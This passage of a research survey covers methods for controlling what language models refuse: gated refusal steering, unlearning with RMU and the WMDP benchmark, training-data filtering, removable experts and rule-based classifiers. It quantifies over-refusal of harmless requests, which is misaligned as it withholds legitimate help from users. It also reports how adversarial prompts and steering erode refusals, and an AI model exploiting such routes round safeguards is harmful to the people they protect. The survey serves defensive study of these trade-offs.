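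In this arrangement, the gate determines how broad the intervention is, rather than the refusal vector. Joad and colleagues found that different refusal directions produce similar trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal, but that matters less if the gate applies the vector only to requests in the target category. The arrangement also suits categories that can be identified accurately from a model's activations but are hard to control by steering, as Sakata and colleagues found for research topics.

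To build a gate for harm in general, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts covering 45 categories and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They then searched over layers and thresholds for the setting that best separated the two groups. The system checks the condition once, when the model processes the prompt, and if the condition is met, it adds the refusal vector at every later step. The table gives refusal rates first for 450 new harmful prompts, then for 500 new harmless ones.

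| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector alone | Refusal vector with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |
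| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |

The gate removed nearly all the over-refusal that the vector alone caused. Harmful requests still got through for two reasons. On NeuralDaredevil, the vector alone stopped 99.1% of them but the gated version stopped only 83.3%, so the gate must have missed many. On Danube 3, the vector itself was weak and stopped only 77.1% even when applied to every request.

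The harmless prompts were easy, however. They were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, from the same collection as the harmless examples used to build the gate. The low refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of how the gate handles harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A gate is a classifier, so it can flag harmless prompts and miss harmful ones. A classifier that uses little compute to decide which requests a stronger one should examine is also a gate.

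### Gates for single categories

Lee and colleagues also built separate gates for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. They rewrote 1,300 ordinary instructions to fit each category, so that the prompts differed mainly in subject. Each gate's contrasting examples came from the other four categories and the original instructions. A gate's breadth, like a steering vector's, depends on its contrasting examples, so a gate for nerve agents would need to include pesticide questions among them.

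A developer can combine gates with simple logic, for example to make the model refuse requests about hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one category, which could be useful for a health assistant. This also worked on four kinds of request that the researchers hadn't used to build the gates, including gambling and financial advice. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others tended to interfere with each other.

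Restricting a model to one category worked better when that category was further in meaning from the rest. A model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Nerve agents and pesticides are much closer to each other in meaning than most of the subjects in this test, so a gate between them would probably make more mistakes. A developer also has to set the gate's threshold again for each new model. Useful values were between 0.0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr's harmfulness gate.

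The task is easier when the target is far from dangerous material, as with political topics. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, removed a reasoning model's refusals on politically sensitive topics while keeping its safety on a standard set of harmful requests. The model, Qwen3-Next, has 80 billion parameters, far more than most models in steering experiments.

*Refusal Steering* also reports that the steering vector has sizeable values in many of its coordinates, and interprets this as evidence against a single refusal direction. That doesn't follow, because a single direction, such as $(1,1,1,1)$, can have non-zero values in every coordinate.

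### Training the categories into a model

Gates and category vectors depend on distinctions that the model already makes. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to label its own refusals. Before refusing, this model writes a categorical refusal token, which marks the type of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova describe the fine-tuning as inducing directions that match the categories.

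The researchers extract these directions and steer with them. They use a probe, a small classifier on the model's activations, to choose for each request whether to steer towards refusal or away from it. This gate can correct both over-refusal and leakage, whereas the gate in the table above could only add refusals. Across several benchmarks, the method reduced refusal of harmless prompts and increased refusal of harmful ones.

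Alagharu and colleagues also learned a way to mix the category directions into a single intervention, which improved both rates too and worked on other models with the same architecture without further training. Since the mixture also worked, much of the benefit may come from using the probe to choose which way to steer. The categories could still be useful to a developer who wants different rules for different subjects, but someone would first need to test whether changing one category affects the others.

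### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

An intervention can pass the usual tests and still cause leakage in conditions they don't cover. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined steering that aims to reduce over-refusal. They define three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which an intervention changes only what it should:

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | How they tested it |
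|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | General knowledge questions, mathematics problems and a measure of fluency |
| Control | Closely related behaviour | Refusal of plainly worded harmful requests |
| Robustness | The same related behaviour under difficult conditions | Refusal of harmful requests with adversarial text added |

The researchers tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four methods add a vector obtained by subtracting averages, training a probe, or optimising the vector directly. The fifth, from Wang and colleagues, removes a false-refusal direction after taking out its overlap with true refusal. In the main experiment, all five used examples of harmful requests to help preserve the models' correct refusals.

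All five methods increased the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the models answered, by 4 to 32 percentage points on the main test set. The models mostly kept their general abilities. The clearest exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score on general knowledge questions fell from 62% to 33% with one of the optimised vectors. Safety on plainly worded harmful requests changed by −10 to +5 points, and most of the changes were not statistically significant.

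On adversarial prompts, however, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. Wang and colleagues' method, which preserved refusal of ordinary harmful requests well, still lowered safety by 9 to 25 points. Its low leakage in earlier tests therefore doesn't carry over to users trying to get past the safeguards.

The models' activations suggest an explanation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful requests with adversarial text had activations much closer to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests with such activations will also affect the disguised harmful ones. Larger reductions in over-refusal often came with larger losses of robustness, but robustness sometimes fell without any gain in usefulness. One optimised vector lowered the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered by 21 points and its safety on adversarial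 prompts by 19 points.

Goyal and Daumé doubt that tuning a vector on known adversarial prompts would protect against new ones. A gate might not solve the problem either, since it uses the same activations and could misclassify a disguised request as harmless.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Two papers presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, try to separate a vector's useful effect from its harmful side effect. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) studied vectors for behaviours with no obvious link to refusal, such as self-awareness, power-seeking and accepting correction from humans. Adding these vectors made the models easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

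An earlier remedy removed the part of the vector along the known refusal direction. Li and Kasneci instead learn which direction $\hat r$ to remove, then rescale the result to the original length. They choose $\hat r$ to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, provided that the intended effect stays close to that of the original vector and refusals of harmless requests become no more likely than in the unsteered model. During the search, they increase the weight on either condition whenever the current solution violates it.

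The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three behaviours and seven test conditions, most of them adversarial. Three of the adversarial methods were not used to find $\hat r$.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
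| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect on Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. The false refusal rate on XSTest was never more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. Removing two directions instead of one from a power-seeking vector made Qwen 7B somewhat safer but more than halved the intended effect.

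Li and Kasneci also removed the limits one at a time, using a vector that makes Llama 3.1 8B more willing to accept correction. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the intended effect is measured on a ten-point scale.

| Limits applied | Unsafe answers (points) | Intended effect | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector, no cleaning | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
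| Both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without the limit on false refusals, the cleaned vector reduced unsafe answers by another 1.4 points but raised over-refusal by 15 points. A developer who measured only leakage would have chosen one of the worst vectors in the table. These results only partly address the robustness problem, because Li and Kasneci didn't clean vectors designed to reduce over-refusal, the kind Goyal and Daumé had tested.

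Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, a workshop paper, do clean a refusal vector. They search for a new vector $v$ that imitates the refusal-steered model on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \lVert z^{v} - z^{\text{refusal}} \rVert^2_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\, \lVert z^{v} - z^{\text{unsteered}} \rVert^2_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $z$ is the activation at a later layer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to harmless prompts. The new vector must have the same length as the original, so the search can't succeed simply by shrinking it. The team tested the results on 318 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 320 plainly worded harmful prompts.

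| Model and vector | Harmless prompts fully answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM improved on the unsteered model in both columns, but it gave up almost three quarters of the refusal vector's reduction in leakage. It did less well on Llama, where it recovered a little under half of the lost harmless answers, only about six prompts, and gave up half of the safety gain. A developer might expect roughly the same result from applying the original refusal vector at half strength.

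The method also depends on which later layer the search uses for comparison, and Aravindan and colleagues have no principled way to choose it. When they cleaned a vector for accepting correction, Qwen answered between 26.6% and 34.1% of harmful prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 28.7% without steering. They also warn that the method may fail when the wanted and unwanted effects overlap in meaning. A vector meant to block requests about nerve agents but allow those about pesticides could easily have this problem.

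## Removing knowledge by unlearning, data filtering and removable parts

Steering vectors and gates leave a model's knowledge in place, so a user who gets past them can still obtain it. Developers can instead try to remove the knowledge. If they succeed, the model can't explain how to make a nerve agent, however a user words the request. But the knowledge is then missing for every user. If the model has lost knowledge the pesticide chemist needs, developers can't restore it by changing a setting, as they could adjust a gate that wrongly blocked her.

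### How RMU works

Most recent work on removing hazardous knowledge starts from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method together with a test of hazardous knowledge. RMU retrains a few of the model's layers with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in F} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} \; + \; \alpha \, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in R} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

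$F$ is the forget set and $R$ is the retain set. At each token $t$, $h(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's activation at the same point. $u$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ sets the length of the target activation, $cu$. The forget part is small when every hazardous text produces this same meaningless activation. The retain part is small when the model processes other texts as it did before. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

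This loss doesn't describe the target category, so the model has to learn it from the two sets of texts, and the category it learns can be much wider than the designer intended. In a simple example, three features describe every text: ordinary language, chemistry, and content specific to nerve agents. An encyclopedia article about a river is $(1,0,0)$, a text about pesticides is $(1,1,0)$, and a text about nerve agents is $(1,1,1)$. Training learns a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum determines how far a text's activation moves towards noise, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. If several sets of weights would work, we assume that training finds the smallest.

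| Forget set | Retain set | Weights learned | Nerve agents | Pesticides | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents | River | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nerve agents | River, pesticides | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nerve agents, pesticides | River | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the pesticide text moves halfway to noise although neither set mentions pesticides. Adding pesticide texts to the retain set prevents this but requires larger weights. Soligo and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning, where the narrow solution was less efficient than the general one. Real models are not this simple, but the example shows why a retain set of general articles may do little to protect subjects close to the target.

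Researchers nevertheless routinely use general articles. The standard retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles on all subjects. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still combined it with the hazardous texts that Li and colleagues had released. Its new method removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU and kept slightly more general knowledge, but it had the same target because it used the same two datasets.

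The balance between the two parts of the loss is also hard to set. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that the best value of $\alpha$ varies a lot between models and datasets. They scored each model by multiplying how much hazardous knowledge it lacked by how much general knowledge it kept, after correcting both for guessing. RMU raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but changed the scores of three other models of similar size by at most 0.01. A variant that learns $\alpha$ during training improved three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0, which happens when a model's general knowledge falls to the level of guessing.

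It is also unclear how much knowledge RMU removes. In their paper on unlearning, Barez and colleagues cite evidence that much of its effect comes from noise that the retrained layers add when they detect a hazardous subject. If so, RMU works partly by blocking access to knowledge that is still in the weights. People can often recover knowledge that unlearning has apparently removed, so leakage measured straight after unlearning is a lower bound, particularly for models anyone can download and retrain.

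### The level of the WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues released RMU with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its final version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

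Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology and computing are at the bottom, and a model should keep them. Instructions for weapons are at the top. WMDP tests the middle level, which includes expert virology and research into software vulnerabilities. On the chemistry ladder, unlearning this level is like unlearning chemical weapons as a whole to remove nerve agent synthesis.

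The target is this broad because the benchmark is public. Publishing weapons instructions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues expected that a model that lost this knowledge would also lose much of the dangerous knowledge. A developer with a private collection of more dangerous texts could use a narrower target, but outside researchers couldn't check the result as easily.

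To limit the effect on harmless users, Li and colleagues included mainly offensive knowledge in WMDP and avoided defensive topics such as biosafety procedures. Some of their choices still affect legitimate research. For example, they included viral vectors, which are important in gene therapy, because they believed that wide public access to this knowledge would bring little benefit and could do harm, though a gene therapy student might well disagree. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer the original model to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

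A model that can't answer the WMDP questions probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the WMDP project, reports in its summary *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning cut WMDP accuracy to chance and barely affected general knowledge. General knowledge was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects. Jiang and colleagues list an MMLU score of 58.1% before RMU and 57.1% after for Zephyr 7B, one of the models in the original experiments.

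An MMLU average can hide damage in the same way as a refusal rate averaged over all traffic. Most MMLU subjects, such as law and history, have nothing to do with weapons, so a model could forget an entire neighbouring field and lose only a point or two overall. Li and colleagues broke their results down by subject and found that their model kept most of its accuracy in college biology and college computer science but lost a lot in virology and computer security. They concluded that RMU unlearns too much.

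The MMLU questions in those two subjects are mostly introductory, so RMU had removed some of the general knowledge the designers meant to keep. A nursing student revising how viruses spread would notice the loss, as would an office administrator learning to secure a network. Losing cybersecurity knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of vulnerabilities may fail to spot and avoid them, for example in code it writes.

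### Choosing the forget set

An expert forget set takes a lot of work to build, and a developer needs a new one for every target. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tested whether a language model could write the forget set given only the name of a field. They asked GPT-4o-mini to divide the field into 10 subfields, then list 20 points about each for four audiences, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. The model wrote five short textbook chapters on each of the resulting 800 points, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

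In this method, GPT-4o-mini's output determines how broad the target is. A designer who types "biosecurity" does not specify whether the target includes vaccines, hand-washing or the history of quarantine, and a quarter of the points are for primary school pupils. The preference for long sentences probably filters out some of the most elementary material, but nobody explicitly defines which knowledge to remove and which to keep.

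Zhu and colleagues compared the textbook sets with the WMDP experts' sets on two models and three unlearning algorithms. They ranked the results by a score that weights forgetting and general ability equally. The expert set scored higher in five of the six biosecurity comparisons and four of the six cybersecurity comparisons, though three of those four differences were less than a point. They describe the two kinds of set as comparable, which fits the cybersecurity results better than the biosecurity results.

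The effect on neighbouring subjects depended on the model as well as the forget set. The table shows accuracy with RR, an algorithm that, like RMU, diverts the model's activations on hazardous texts. Each figure after unlearning is an average over the three best settings.

| Model and forget set | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU | College biology | College medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 67.5% | 59.6% | 72.9% | 57.8% |
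| Mistral 7B, expert set | 28.0% | 59.4% | 69.7% | 56.8% |
| Mistral 7B, textbook set | 31.8% | 47.7% | 56.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 71.0% | 63.8% | 74.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, expert set | 29.2% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, textbook set | 37.7% | 58.1% | 73.4% | 59.9% |

With the expert set, Mistral lost nearly all its hazardous knowledge and almost nothing else. With the same texts and algorithm, Llama 3 lost about 17 points in college biology and 20 in college medicine. The textbook set damaged Mistral heavily and Llama 3 only a little, though it also removed less of Llama 3's hazardous knowledge. Designers therefore can't tell how broadly a forget set will remove knowledge just by reading it, and have to test the neighbouring subjects on each model.

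The paper also tested RMU in biosecurity, but its table appears to have swapped the two models' MMLU scores. The scores listed for Llama 3 are almost the same as the original Mistral's, even for a forget set that removed nothing. The cybersecurity figures for RMU don't have this problem. With the expert set, both models fell to about 24% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Mistral's accuracy in computer security fell only from 66.0% to 64.3%, while Llama 3's ended at 25.0%, no better than guessing.

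A poor forget set can damage a model's abilities far outside the field it covers. Zhu and colleagues used RMU on Mistral with a cybersecurity set that another team had collected from the web and filtered with simple rules. Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, though its knowledge of computer security barely changed. Zhu and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 forget the Harry Potter novels. With excerpts from the novels as the forget set, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.3% to 20.6%, and it still answered 36.8% of questions about the books correctly. With textbook-style chapters about the novels, accuracy fell only to 73.3% on mathematics and to 26.2% on the books. Novels consist mostly of ordinary English, so an algorithm that pushes all of it towards noise will probably damage much more than the model's knowledge of the plot.

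Varied texts also seem to help. When the researchers skipped the steps that divide the field and list points for different audiences, the chapters became more repetitive. The average score fell from 17.8 to 14.2 in biosecurity but barely changed in cybersecurity.

Developers will rarely get the forget set right the first time. Barez and colleagues expect designers to redefine the target repeatedly as they discover new forms of the harmful ability. They also point out that each new round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged, so the losses accumulate.

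### Results in other sciences

WMDP questions resemble the texts that researchers use for unlearning, so they are a favourable test of it. Jiang and colleagues tested RMU on SoSBench, their set of harmful science requests. The table shows how often two models' answers violated the safety policy.

| Subject | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B with RMU | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x7B with RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
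| Biology | 93.0% | 87.0% | 79.2% | 57.2% |
| Chemistry | 75.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Medicine | 91.0% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Pharmacology | 98.0% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Physics | 91.4% | 92.2% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Psychology | 93.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| All six | 90.3% | 89.6% | 80.6% | 77.5% |

The improvement was almost entirely in biology. In the other five subjects, the rate moved by no more than three points in either direction, and it hardly changed even in medicine, which depends on biology. Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the models becoming worse at biology. They conclude that deciding exactly which knowledge to remove is still difficult.

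The benchmark may be unfair to RMU in two ways. Jiang and colleagues describe the removed content as covering biology, chemistry and "cybernetics", but other papers that use WMDP's forget texts unlearn only biosecurity and cybersecurity. If the same texts were used for these models, the forget set didn't cover most of the benchmark, and the lack of improvement there is what a narrow intervention should produce. The judge also counted an answer as a violation if the model complied at all, even when the content was only partly correct. A model that has forgotten a subject may still try to answer, so its violation rate can stay high after it has lost the useful knowledge.

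Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem, because they measure knowledge but not refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote the WMDP questions without their answer options and gave two ordinary models both versions. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They chose the right option about equally often whether or not they refused the open-ended version.

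The models' activations show the same difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations on open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues traced the difference to the instruction to reply with a letter. When they switched off the parts of the model that select the letter, the probability of refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The results were weaker for the second model, Qwen3 8B.

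A model can't get a low WMDP score by refusing, which is partly an advantage for unlearning research. But the score doesn't measure the leakage rate, because a model with a high score may still decline most of the same questions in ordinary use. A developer who wants to know how much harmful help users get also has to test open-ended requests.

### A narrower cut with sparse autoencoders

RMU affects every text that resembles the forget set. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to choose the target more precisely, because a researcher can look for latents that respond to particular hazardous topics. Barez and colleagues list a method of this kind by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, who described it in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). If latent $i$ fires with strength $f_i(x)$ along direction $d_i$, the intervention is roughly

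$$x' = x - k\, f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Setting $k = 1$ cancels the latent's contribution, and a larger $k$ reverses it. Where the latent doesn't fire, $f_i(x)$ is zero and the activation stays the same, so no separate gate is needed.

Farrell and colleagues tested the method on small Gemma models with WMDP's biosecurity questions. Cancelling a latent's contribution had little effect, so they reversed it instead. Reversing a single biology latent made the model fail some of the questions, with very little damage elsewhere. Removing more biology knowledge required reversing several latents at once, which caused side effects similar to RMU's or worse.

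Feature absorption can also make a latent fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, and those cases would then leak. The method doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge is still in the model. It is closer to Lee and colleagues' gated steering than to removal.

### Filtering the training data

Filters on training data usually remove whole documents. If a review article on viruses is removed because of one dangerous paragraph, the model isn't trained on the rest of the article either. A filter is therefore broader when hazardous and harmless material often appear in the same documents.

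O'Brien and colleagues built two filters for *Deep Ignorance*. In the weaker one, a text classifier classified about 47% of the documents caught by the keyword list as safe. These were probably largely ordinary biology and medicine, since documents on other subjects rarely contain two of the listed terms.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities after filtering, which was also much more durable than unlearning. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, outperforming models with safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. But unrelated abilities are easy to preserve, as the MMLU averages for RMU showed. The students and clinicians most likely to be affected ask about virology and microbiology, which are close to the filter's target.

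*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) tested a filter with a wider target. Anthropic scored documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, the model's margin over random guessing shrank by about a third, with no significant loss on general tests. The filter therefore still left a lot of leakage. A stricter threshold would remove more harmful information, but also more harmless science.

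Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has since used the approach in a leading model. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company left cyberattack material out of the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its failure rate doubled, which might matter to an attacker who needs many steps to succeed in a row. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

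Hacking is probably harder to filter out than weapons biology. Much of it consists of reading code, finding mistakes and testing ideas, which ordinary programmers also do. In Barez and colleagues' terms, a model can rebuild this capability from harmless pieces of knowledge. A filter broad enough to prevent this would have to remove a lot of general programming, and few customers would want the resulting model.

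### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Filtering requires training a new model, and RMU changes weights that the rest of the model also uses. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, REX, which collects hazardous knowledge in one part of an already trained model and then deletes that part. Earlier methods collected the knowledge during the original training, when a developer can control where new knowledge goes.

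It relies on a mixture of experts, a design common in large models. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, has 256 experts per layer and routes each token to eight of them.

REX first counts how often each expert handles hazardous and general text. If one expert processes 33% of hazardous tokens and 30% of general ones, while another processes 15% and 2%, the first handles more hazardous text, but the second is more specialised, with a difference of 13 points compared with 3. REX copies the eight most specialised experts in each layer, weakens the originals, and then continues training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, while general text can change only the original experts and is processed without the copies. The router learns to send hazardous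 tokens to the copies. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is no longer reinforced and gradually fades.

Finally, the researchers delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to what is left. They keep the deleted experts, so they can assemble a full version for authorised users. In Qwen3.5, putting the experts back raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 32.4% to 80.8%.

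A control experiment supports the idea that these experts hold hazardous knowledge in particular. In Intern-S2, another of the models, deleting them lowered biosecurity accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9% on average. But 64.3% is still far above chance, and in Gemma 4 the deletion lowered accuracy by only six points. Much of the hazardous knowledge stays in the rest of the model, so REX needs RMU to suppress it.

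The next table compares REX with RMU alone in biosecurity. The middle rows show the models after the same ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions, with the life-science material left out.

| Measure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| WMDP, RMU | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| WMDP, REX | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| WMDP, RMU then fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
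| WMDP, REX with fine-tuning | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| MMLU, original | 82.4% | 85.0% | 74.3% |
| MMLU, RMU | 82.4% | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| MMLU, REX | 77.2% | 81.0% | 68.7% |

RMU did much better here than in the tests by Atil and colleagues, perhaps because Jin and colleagues tuned it separately for each model. RMU and REX initially removed similar amounts of hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning, most of it had returned in two of the RMU models and more than half in the third, while at least half of what REX removed stayed removed in all three. Part of REX's advantage comes from deleting the extra experts only after the full model has been fine-tuned, which also removes any hazardous knowledge those experts regain. The results therefore apply to fine-tuning by the developer before release, and are weaker evidence of what other people could do with the model later.

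REX reduced general knowledge more than RMU did in every model. In Qwen3.5, it lowered the MMLU score by 5.2 points compared with the original model. Most of that loss was in ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the MMLU questions. The paper's summary reports a change of less than three points, but that figure compares the model with and without the extra experts.

| Model | Biology and health subjects | All other subjects | Biology and health share of the loss |
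|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% | 57% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 58% |

In Qwen3.5, a loss of 20 points on 15% of the questions lowers the average by 3 points, more than half of the total drop. The model is almost as good as before for a lawyer or a historian, but it gets one in three of a medical student's questions wrong, up from about one in eight. Removing cybersecurity knowledge had a similar effect on four computer science subjects, which lost between 15 and 23 points. These subjects make up only 3% of MMLU, so their losses barely lowered the average.

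RMU can be far more selective than REX. When Jin and colleagues applied the same light round of RMU to the original Intern-S2, without moving or deleting any experts, WMDP accuracy fell to 33.3%, close to the 29.6% with REX. Accuracy in the biology and health subjects fell only to 85.8%, compared with 68.2% with REX. In Gemma 4, however, the separately tuned RMU did as much damage to these subjects as REX. In Intern-S2, fine-tuning brought WMDP accuracy back up to 81.0%.

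Jin and colleagues interpret the Intern-S2 result to mean that RMU suppresses answers to the hazardous questions but leaves the surrounding knowledge intact. REX removes both the answers and the surrounding knowledge. The surrounding biology may let the hazardous knowledge return so easily, in which case a durable removal would have to be fairly broad. But the researchers didn't test this, and their general training text was educational web pages with no special protection for biology. Adding harmless virology and medicine to that text would show whether REX can preserve what a medical student needs to know and still remove the hazardous knowledge durably.

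## Classifiers that work from written rules

Removing hazardous biology from a model can also remove knowledge that a medical student needs. If a developer uses a classifier instead and makes the target category too wide, they can rewrite the rules without changing the model.

### From rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds classifiers from a constitution, a set of written rules that lists prohibited and allowed content. The paper's published example, on chemical weapons, prohibits conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of most tightly controlled substances. It also prohibits help with evading controls on these chemicals. The allowed list has dozens of entries, including the chemistry of cooking, batteries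 and metallurgy.

A language model trained to help with any request, however harmful, then writes example requests for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers discard refusals and expand the remaining set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks. They fine-tune two language models on these examples and ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the protected model's answer as it is written, estimating after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful.

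The last step is to set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench.

The rules define the target category, but the examples, the thresholds and the starting model also affect what the classifier catches. Classifiers built from a model with ordinary safety training did worse than those built from a model without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model classify harm more broadly than the rules do. For example, it may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

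One part of the target is deliberately broad. The classifiers also flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message says. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous request, but it blocks someone inventing a language for a novel.

### Why the allowed list matters

The allowed list contains three groups of topics: harmless chemistry, harmful requests on other subjects, such as phishing, and harmless topics outside chemistry. The first two groups are there so that the classifier learns not to block a request only because it involves chemistry or only because it is dangerous. Some topics in the third group, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up farm production, use the same words as the prohibited list, so that those words alone don't trigger a block.

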